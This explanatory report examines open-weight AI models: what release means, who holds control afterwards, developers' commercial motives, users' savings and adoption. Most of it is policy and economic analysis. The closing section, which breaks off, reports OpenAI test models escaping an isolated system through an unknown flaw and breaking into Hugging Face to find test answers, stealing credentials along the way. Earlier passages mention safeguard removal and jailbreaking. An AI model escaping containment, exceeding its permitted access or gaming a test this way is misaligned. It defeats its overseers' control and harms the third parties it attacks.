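# Open-weight AI models: who gains from release, who can prevent misuse, and what this means for regulation

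## What open-weight models are, and who makes, hosts, adapts and uses them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, change and run. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the parameters, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, the interface through which outside software sends it requests. A company's choice between the two affects many people who have no say in it. Start-ups build products on open-weight models, and the developer's rivals lose customers to those models. Governments promote open-weight models for some purposes and fear them for others, partly because nobody can recall the parameters once they are published.

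### Weights, open weights and open source

Engineers call these parameters weights. They are the numbers a model uses in the long series of calculations that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A training program sets the weights by running the model on a vast number of examples and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. In a 2024 report on open models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described parameters as encoding what a model has learned.

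Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Fine-tuning, or further training a finished model, changes its behaviour for a small fraction of that cost. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore gets most of what the money paid for and can alter the model.

Companies and newspapers often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. According to its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer must share the software that prepared the training data, the software that trained the model, the resulting parameters, and all the training data that the law allows the developer to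 pass on. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. OLMo and Pythia, both from non-profit research groups, passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked some of the required components or had incompatible licences.

The difference matters to anyone who builds on a model. Someone who has only the weights can keep using a model and fine-tune it, but cannot rebuild it from a different mixture of data or try another architecture. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search systems, warns that an organisation in this position may reach a "dead end" if the original developer stops publishing new versions. The difference matters much less for misuse, because removing a model's refusals requires the weights and a few examples, but not the original training data. Licences that forbid harmful uses also offer limited protection. *Beyond the Binary*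 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an allegation that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

### From a hosted service to a free download

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access to AI models. At the first, the developer keeps the model entirely to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. At the next three, the developer keeps the weights but offers the model inside an application (the image generator Midjourney), sells access through an API (Claude 4), or lets customers fine-tune the model through the API (GPT-5). At the fifth, the public can download the weights, as with Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The last two levels add public data and code, one under licences that restrict use and the other with no restrictions. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*,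 places the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights, because the developer then loses its remaining operational control.

Developers also differ in when they publish the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest GPT-2 weights 264 days after announcing the model, whereas the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss could be downloaded on the day of the announcement. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Z.AI, also Chinese, released GLM-5.3 in more stages in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, it first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This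 account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI staff helped to write.

Downloading a model's weights may be free, but running the model requires suitable hardware. The larger version of gpt-oss runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips on which AI models run. A small hospital could therefore download K3's weights for free and still be able to run them only on someone else's machines.

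### What changes at download

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to base access to a model on its capabilities, lists ways a developer can intervene when it hosts its own model: it can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Safeguards are measures against harmful use, either trained into the model or run around it by whoever hosts it. The developer loses all these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safeguards, connect it to other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

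*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when the paper was written. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but everyone with a copy would have decided whether to install it.

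Hosting sites can still take down a released model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision, because neither measure removes copies that people already hold. Some developers also release models without a hosting site, as the French company Mistral did with Mixtral 8x7B, which it shared over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator.

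Closed models are not fully secure. Users find prompts that get around a hosted model's refusals (jailbreaking), and customers have undone safeguards through fine-tuning APIs, but the host has a chance to notice and respond. Many users are drawn to open-weight models partly because the developer loses control of them. A clinic or a bank, for example, can run a downloaded model without sharing its data with anyone.

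### The chain of actors

After a model is released, other companies and people hold whatever control over it remains. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* gives the fullest account of who they are. It grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub.

The original developer trains the model and publishes the weights. Adapters may then fine-tune the model for legal drafting or for a language the developer neglected, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or remove its refusals. Hosting sites store the original and its variants for download. Inference providers run models on their own machines and sell access, so a customer without 64 accelerators can still use Kimi K3. Deployers build a model into a product for others, and end users either use that product or run the weights themselves. The model's use can also harm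 third parties who never used it, such as a person whose face someone has put into a fake sexual image.

One company often fills several of these roles. Moonshot developed Kimi K3 and was also its first inference provider, and a hosting site may sell inference alongside downloads. Oversight depends on whose machines run the model, because whoever runs it for others can see their requests. The table below follows the Partnership's map but, for this reason, separates inference providers from hosting sites.

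| Actor | What it can see after release | What it can stop after release |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Public discussion, user reports, variants that people post openly, and traffic on any copy it hosts itself | Its own hosted service and downloads from its official pages, but no copy that others hold |
| Adapter | The same, for its own variant | Further downloads of its variant from its own pages |
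| Hosting site | Who uploads which model, the documentation, download totals and complaints, but not what people do with a file on their own machines | Listing and download on its site, and the accounts of uploaders, but not copies stored or reposted elsewhere |
| Inference provider | Requests and outputs that pass through its machines, and the accounts behind them | Individual requests, customers or a whole model on its service, though customers can move elsewhere |
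| Deployer | How people use its product | Harmful requests and abusive users within that product |
| End user | Their own use | Their own use; with a local copy, they can also switch the safeguards off |
| Harmed third party | The harm itself, and often not the model or the person behind it | Nothing directly; they can complain to a platform, the police or a court |

These positions interact. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and think the interaction between these groups matters more than the strength of any one of them. An ordinary user does not need the skill to remove safeguards if a professional team has already done so and posted the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image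 models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The Partnership on AI uses the example of intimate images made without consent to show how different actors can help prevent misuse. Developers can screen such material out of the training data, developers and adapters can add filters, hosting sites can ban models built to make such images, and deployers can detect and report attempts to make them. Social media platforms can limit the spread of the images. Dividing the work this way can leave no one responsible, and it remains unclear who should answer for the harm when someone modifies a model and misuses it.

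### Marginal risk and the decision to release

People who might misuse a new model already have search engines, textbooks and earlier models, so analysts tend to judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it is greater with public weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and lesser models, and greater than the risk from weights that developers have already published. It treated benefits the same way. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that each release in a series may add little risk compared with the last while the total risk grows a great deal.

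Even a well-measured marginal risk may not guide the decision, because the developer who decides bears only part of the consequences. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decider an externality. A simple sum shows the effect. Let B be the developer's own benefit from publishing the weights and C its own cost, including any subscription income it gives up. Let H be the added harm, and s the share of that harm that the developer must pay for. A developer that considers only its own interest releases when

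B > C + sH.

If S is the benefit to everyone else, society as a whole gains when

B + S > C + H.

Commey starts from a similar rule, in which a private laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of harm it internalises, with later harm counting for less.

Two invented cases, in arbitrary units, show how the two tests can give different results. In both, the developer bears 2% of the harm, so s = 0.02.

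- **Too much release.** Suppose B = 40, C = 10, S = 100 and H = 150. The developer compares 40 with 10 + 3 = 13 and releases. Society receives 140 in benefits and bears 160 in costs and harm, a loss of 20.
- **Too little release.** Suppose B = 10, C = 20, S = 100 and H = 20. The developer compares 10 with 20 + 0.4 = 20.4 and withholds. Society would have received 110 and borne 40, a gain of 70.

Society's net gain differs from the developer's by S − (1 − s)H, the benefits the developer does not collect minus the harm it does not bear. In the first case the difference is 100 − 147 = −47, so society loses 20 although the developer gains 27. In the second it is 100 − 19.6 = 80.4, so society gains 70 even after counting the developer's loss of 10.4.

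The two errors need different corrections. Making the developer pay for more than a fifth of the harm would stop the first release. It would not bring about the second, because the developer's cost exceeds its benefit even if it pays for none of the harm. The developer would make the second release only if it received some extra reward, such as a grant of more than 10.4.

Companies could plausibly make both errors in practice. Commey argues that a company may release too much when releasing a model wins users, undercuts a competitor's product or sets a technical standard, while other people are harmed by misuse. It may release too little when a hosted service protects its revenue and usage data, and it ignores the security benefits outsiders would have gained from the weights.

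The sum also treats H as known, when in practice the developer has only a forecast. A host that expects a harm of 20 and discovers that it is heading for 150 can withdraw the model and avoid at least some of the remaining harm, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. Commey's baseline therefore adds a separate one-off penalty to open releases for copies that nobody can recall. The size of that penalty is an assumption, as are most of the model's other inputs. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, and each comes out best under some set of values.

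## Companies that publish weights: the case for open release

Companies that publish weights argue that open release benefits many people besides themselves, and that restricting it could make AI less safe. Their fullest joint statement is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter to American policymakers dated 24 July. It originally carried 25 names, including the chip maker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising them. The letter does not mention China, but it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

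### The signatories' case

The signatories first argue that a start-up, university or hospital can build on an advanced open-weight model without training its own or paying a leading developer's prices for every task. A company that sorts thousands of routine emails a day could use a small open model for that work and keep a more expensive model for what the signatories call "genuine frontier problems".

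They also expect more competition, and not only between model developers. Many companies can run and adapt the same published model, so cloud companies, chip makers and software firms have to compete for its users. Those users also gain control, because they can keep their data in-house, test the model on their own work, choose where to run it, and take their fine-tuned version with them if they change supplier.

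On safety, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI and that defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many researchers can look for faults and develop safeguards.

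The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories conclude that governments should support open models rather than prohibit them. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a normal technique. They accept targeted measures against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" but do not explain how to distinguish these efforts from legitimate distillation. Companies disagree most about whether a developer may train on a competitor's outputs without permission.

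The points about access, competition and control follow fairly directly from what a download allows, at least for organisations that can buy or rent the hardware. The safety argument has larger gaps. Evidence that closed models can fail does not show that open ones fail less often. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which programmers can make safer by reading the code, finding the faulty line and distributing a correction. Researchers cannot yet read a model's weights in this way, and a corrected model protects only the people who install it. Defenders could also get strong models without a public release, as Z.AI's security partners did before the company published GLM-5.3. They would then depend on the developer for access, which is a real disadvantage for a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software.

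The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If a regulator waited for such harm before acting on a model with published weights, copies would already have spread. The signatories acknowledge the cause of this problem but do not say how they would deal with it.

### How a free model can pay for itself

The letter describes benefits to the public but does not explain why a company would train a costly model and then give it away. Companies have several commercial reasons to do so, and each holds only under certain conditions.

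**Selling chips and computing.** Nvidia sells the chips on which most models run, while Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing through their clouds. People use models and computing together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed such goods, called complements, in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, the ingredients of brass. His analysis can explain why a seller of computing might pay for a model and give it away.

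Suppose that each task a customer runs requires both a model and some computing. One company sells the only good model at a price of m per task, and another sells the only suitable computing at h per task. Customers run fewer tasks as the combined price rises, so the number of tasks is

Q = 100 − (m + h).

Running costs are ignored to keep the sum short.

1. Each company chooses the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. The model seller's income, m × Q, is highest when m = (100 − h)/2. By the same reasoning, the computing seller chooses h = (100 − m)/2. Both conditions hold only when m and h are each 33.3. Customers then pay 66.7 per task and run 33.3 tasks, and each company earns about 1,111.
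2. Someone now publishes an equally good model, and m falls to zero. The computing seller's best price rises to 50. Customers still pay less in total than before, so they run 50 tasks, and the computing seller earns 2,500.
3. The free model has raised the computing seller's income by about 1,389. That company would therefore profit from developing and publishing the model itself, provided that doing so cost less than 1,389.

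The company that used to sell the model loses its entire income of 1,111. In real markets, chips and models each have more than one seller, but Nvidia's behaviour fits the pattern. It publishes open models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra. Cloud companies also benefit from models that others pay to train. When Meta released the weights of its large model Muse Spark Open in October 2026, customers could get them through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

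This reason no longer applies if another company has already published an equally good model, because the chip maker then gets the extra demand without paying for it. It is also weaker if customers run the model on someone else's hardware. Meta advertised that Muse Spark Open could run on two Apple desktop computers, and a cloud company earns nothing from a customer who does that. Nvidia has another reason to hold back, since developers of closed models buy many of its chips and would buy fewer if free models took away their income.

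**Weakening a rival's paid product.** In Cournot's model, the company selling the AI model loses. A company that earns its money elsewhere may be happy to impose that loss on a rival. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) applies this reasoning to Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have already paid to train their existing models, so their incentive to publish one depends on how much each would give up by doing so. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, whereas its rivals sell access to models directly. Patience expects Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that Meta published in August 2026, to push down prices for simple work such as classification and summarising, but not for the most demanding tasks. Patience works for Futurum, an advisory firm whose clients have included companies covered in the analysis.

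This reason for releasing weights stops applying as Meta becomes a seller of AI itself. Meta now has a paid API and a coding product, and it plans to charge people who want more computing than its free services provide. It could lose any customer for these products to a free copy of its own model.

**Winning foreign users and their trust.** DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI sell to foreign customers who may not want to send confidential data to a company in China. These customers can download the weights, test the model and run it on their own machines. The strategy has won users. According to Patience, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI (under its older name, Zhipu) took a large share of Hugging Face downloads while activity around Meta's Llama models stalled. Quality probably helped too. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi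 K3 beat Meta's model 85 to 76.4 on a coding test in Meta's own comparison.

Open release is worth less to these companies once foreign customers trust their hosted services. It would also lose much of its commercial value if foreign governments banned the models. The Chinese government has its own aims for Chinese open models, and those aims may outlast the companies' commercial reasons for releasing them.

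**Attracting staff and outside improvements.** DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work, and that openness earns a company respect and makes it attractive to join. Outsiders can also improve the product. Developers outside Meta maintain vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs that run Muse Spark Open and many other models.

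However, rivals can use the same improvements, and outsiders lose interest when a model falls behind. Staff may also care less about openness than about money. In 2025 Meta, then the best-known American publisher of weights, offered recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*.

**Selling hosting or support.** Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten sell access to open models that other companies have trained. Meta named seven such inference providers when it released Muse Spark Open, and six of them appear on the later list of signatories to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Companies can also sell support. Patience notes that Muse Glimmer's licence gives a computer maker no support, no schedule of safety updates and no protection against legal claims. A business that wants these has to buy them. IBM's subsidiary Red Hat, another signatory,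 has long sold support for free software.

A developer that hosts its own open model has to compete with providers that paid nothing to train it. As more providers offer it, the price should fall towards the cost of running it. The developer can keep an advantage by starting earlier, running the model more efficiently or restricting what other hosts may do.

### How Chinese developers earn money from open models

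Chinese developers mostly sell the service of running and installing their models. Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before releasing the weights, and even after the release most customers lacked the hardware and had to pay someone to run the model. Z.AI also sold access to GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights. In the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong stock market listing, Z.AI reported that most of its 2024 revenue came from installing models on customers' own premises. Open weights can help that business because a bank or ministry can try a model before paying for installation.

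DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. In March 2025 it published a calculation that its hosted service would take in about $562,000 a day if it charged its higher rate for all traffic, against about $87,000 for renting chips. DeepSeek acknowledged that its real income was much lower, because its app was free and many API customers paid less. The calculation also leaves out the cost of research and training. It shows that a company can charge well above its running costs for a model whose weights are public, but not that the difference pays for the next model.

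### Meta's changes of course

Meta's reasoning about open release has shifted since it launched the Llama family in February 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, writes that Llama gave Meta influence over the industry while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, accepted that trade-off, arguing that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue. By July 2025 he was saying that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nolan (2025) reports both statements in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

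Meta's commercial position had also changed. Llama 4 had disappointed many users in 2025, and critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the tests used to rank models. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, made its co-founder Alexandr Wang chief AI officer and reorganised its research. The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, was a closed model released in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would later include open models.

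On 5 August 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, again with closed weights. Five days later it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, and said it would also release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Patience interprets this as a reversal made in response to events. That may overstate the change, given what Zuckerberg had promised in April, although Meta did not mention open weights when it launched Muse Spark 1.2.

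In August, Meta gave mainly political reasons for open release. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, calls for a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and warns against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others raise. He also wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones and argued that delaying American releases by even a month could help foreign competitors. Nolan adds that Meta had less public motives, since it needed to regain momentum after weak models and reassure investors.

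In 2025 Zuckerberg treated the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution, but a year later he treated its concentration as the greater danger. A company can act on both concerns by publishing good models and keeping its best one private, and Meta has so far done roughly that. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without deciding whether to publish the weights. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, built from the earlier version 1.2.

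Meta's licences also reflect its interests. It published Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with few conditions, but set stricter terms for Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Riley reports that developers can adapt Muse Spark Open or build it into their own software for free, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Meta also forbids military and critical infrastructure uses and requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. These terms let Meta share the model with people who may extend its influence, while limiting how larger companies can profit from a model it paid to train.

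### What a developer loses by publishing

Meta's hosting clause addresses only one of the losses that follow a release. The table separates losses that depend on misuse from those a developer would suffer even if no one misused the model.

| Loss | How it arises | Does it rise with misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Customers run the model themselves or buy access from another host | No |
| Usage data | The developer no longer sees requests, outputs or failures on other people's machines | No |
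| Secrecy | Competitors can study the model's design and train their own models on its outputs | No |
| Reputation | The public connects a harmful use with the developer | Yes |
| Legal costs | Victims or governments hold the developer responsible | Yes, where the law allows it |

Usage data may be the most expensive loss for Meta. When it launched Muse Spark 1.2, it offered API customers a steep discount if they let it train on their prompts and the model's answers. Patience points out that Meta gets no such data from a downloaded copy. In return, Meta does not have to pay for the computing when people run the model on their own machines.

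Lost revenue, usage data and secrecy count toward C, the developer's own cost in the earlier comparison, and do not depend on how common misuse is. Only legal costs and damage to the developer's reputation count toward sH, the part of the harm that falls back on the developer. That part may be small, because the public may never learn which model someone misused.

Companies still take some precautions. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was publishing the weights, and it reported that the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. Zuckerberg has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether the company follows them. This could restrain an executive who is eager to publish. But the directors serve Meta's shareholders, who bear little of the harm to outsiders, and when Patience wrote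 in August, the directors had not yet had to rule on a frontier model.

Patience's point that training costs are already spent explains why a company might publish a model it has already trained, but not why it would pay to train the next one. Meta expects capital spending of at least $130 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow in the second quarter was 91% lower than a year earlier. If open models do not eventually bring in advertising, subscriptions or device sales, its investors have reason to ask for closed ones.

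### Whether the signatories' interests weaken their arguments

Most signatories of the July letter stand to gain from what they ask for. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell defences against the attacks the letter describes. These interests don't make the letter's arguments unsound, but they matter most for claims that readers can't check themselves.

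Anyone can check the claims about access and control by downloading a model, running it without an internet connection and confirming that no data leaves the machine. The letter also claims that customers want cheaper models and more choice of supplier. The list of signatories is some evidence for this, because it includes companies that mainly use AI, such as Uber, Spotify and Siemens. They are self-interested, but their interest is that of customers.

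The security companies among the signatories have expertise relevant to the claim that openness helps defenders more than attackers, but the letter presents no measurements, and their stake in open release is a good reason to ask for some. That stake also helps explain why the signatories do not estimate the harm from misuse or name any ability that would make a model too dangerous to publish, and why none of their requests would make a developer bear more of the harm that follows a release.

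Commercial interest cannot fully explain support for open release, because some of that support comes from people with no stake in Meta's profits. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, agreed with Zuckerberg in August about open-source AI. The group sees open models as a defence against control by a few oligarchs, though its support provides no evidence about misuse.

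Tom's Hardware observed that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although this was only loosely true of Meta, whose Muse Spark was closed at the time. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days after the letter. Because the letter obliges nobody to publish anything, Google and OpenAI could support other companies' freedom to release weights, and their own, while continuing to sell their best models only as hosted services.

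## Start-ups, developers and end users: the case for running models themselves

The companies behind the July letter claimed to speak for start-ups and other users, who have their own reasons for choosing open models. They pay less, they can alter the model, they can keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can later change the terms or cut them off. Many users get only the lower price. A business that uses DeepSeek's hosted service pays less than it would pay OpenAI, but it still hands over its data and relies on DeepSeek's machines.

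### What users save

Suppliers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a word. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in September 2026 open models cost an average of about $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70. These figures rest partly on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US businesses. They appear in a Chinese newspaper report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

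The price difference matters most to heavy users. The telecoms company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. At Menlo's average prices, that would cost $31,500 a day on closed models and $5,850 on open ones, a saving of about $9.4 million a year. AT&T already runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. In January, the dating company Tinder expected to spend $1 million on AI over the year. By July its bill was running at $10 million a year, and it has begun sending some user requests to open models.

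Other companies find that the savings from a cheaper model aren't worth the extra work. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* quotes Jon Gordner, whose new start-up makes a document editor for programmers. He would rather pay for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models than spend two or three more weeks fixing a cheaper model's mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how AT&T and Gordner can both be right. Suppose a task takes a million tokens, so that the open model saves $0.57 at Menlo's prices. If it makes one extra mistake in every hundred tasks, and each mistake takes $57 worth of an employee's time to fix, the saving is gone. The best closed models cost more than the closed average, so replacing them saves more, and a programmer could tolerate somewhat more mistakes. A company that sorts customer messages can leave many more mistakes unfixed than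 one that sells software.

Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* describes how Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech estimated what users could save if they chose models only on price and test scores. They followed traffic from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. Users sent nearly 80% of their tokens to closed models, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models averaged 89.6% of closed models' test performance and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks. Nagle and Yue estimated that replacing closed models with open ones that were both cheaper and better on the tests would have cut spending by more than 70%, which they scaled up to about $25 billion a year for the whole market.

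That total is probably too high because it leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle accepts can be large for a company that has built its tools around one model. It also assumes that the whole market resembles OpenRouter, which handles about 1% of spending on running models. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most, yet they still paid mainly for closed models. Either they overlooked a large saving or they saw differences in quality that the tests don't measure. Nagle, who is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, thinks many companies underestimate how well open models perform.

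### How many have switched

Estimates of adoption depend heavily on whose customers are counted. The web company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to many models, and it publishes monthly totals. *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July. Its open-weight figures include only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI, which are all Chinese companies.

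| Source | Whose use it covers | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastwood, on Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter customers, May to September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% |
| Vercel | Customers of its gateway, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| 岳, on Menlo Ventures | US businesses, September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

Open models take a much smaller share of spending than of tokens because their tokens are cheap. Anthropic collected 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July for 30% of the tokens. But open models' share of spending there more than doubled in a month, almost entirely because of Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Open models' share of tokens reached 56% in August, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

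Most businesses have not moved to open models. The payments company Ramp found that only 6.1% of its customers that buy AI paid for a platform serving open models in July, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). A few heavy users can therefore account for much of the growth in tokens. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open models were far from the norm in large companies, though more popular in highly regulated industries. Gateway data also excludes models that people run on their own machines, and so misses the users with the most control.

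Menlo Ventures estimated that Chinese developers receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open models, including 61% for Moonshot's Kimi models, while Meta's Llama receives 7%. Since open models account for only 4% of all model spending, Chinese open models receive less than 4% of the total. Menlo finished its survey nineteen days before Meta published Muse Spark Open, so its figures don't cover that model. The firm is a partner of Anthropic, as a banner on Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) shows, so it has little reason to exaggerate the success of Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

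Chinese models accounted for more than 30% of the tokens US companies used on OpenRouter every week from early February 2026, up from an average of 11% over the previous year, according to Human Progress. By July the share was about 60%, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

Chinese developers have a much narrower lead in downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records for 851,000 models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. More than half went to models from unaffiliated individuals and international online groups. Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because one copy may serve a million customers or sit unused on a laptop.

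### Adaptation, privacy and continued access

A company that has a model's weights can train the model further on its own work and sell the result. The American company Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026). Few businesses do this. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that, in Menlo's survey, 10% of AI developers gave a model further training in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those developers relied on outside partners.

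Many more people benefit from adaptations made by others. Longpre and colleagues found that three online groups that repackage models, for example by compressing them to fit ordinary computers, accounted for over 22% of downloads in the latest year. Their versions can run on cheaper hardware, but users have to trust the group that repackaged the model as well as its original developer.

Privacy depends on who runs the model. Some users run Chinese models themselves, but Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many pay American hosting companies so that their data stays in the United States. This keeps the data from the model's developer, though the hosting company can still see it.

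Access can also end without warning. In June 2026, US export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for about three weeks. When the model returned, daily traffic to it on Vercel's gateway returned to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Many earlier customers had apparently moved their work elsewhere, though Vercel does not report where. A start-up with its own copy of an open model would not have had to move. It would still need the developer to release new versions and its government to allow it to keep using the current one.

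Some companies also worry that their supplier will become their competitor. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that open models reduce the risk of a laboratory launching a rival product.

### When closed models refused to help Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face found that a supplier's safeguards could fail it as badly as the withdrawal of a model. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It had reduced their refusals for the test and confined them to an isolated system. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation whose former research chief co-wrote a post-mortem, the models found an unknown flaw in the one program that connected this system to the outside, escaped through it, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

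They got in by planting a malicious dataset that ran their code on one of Hugging Face's machines. They then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

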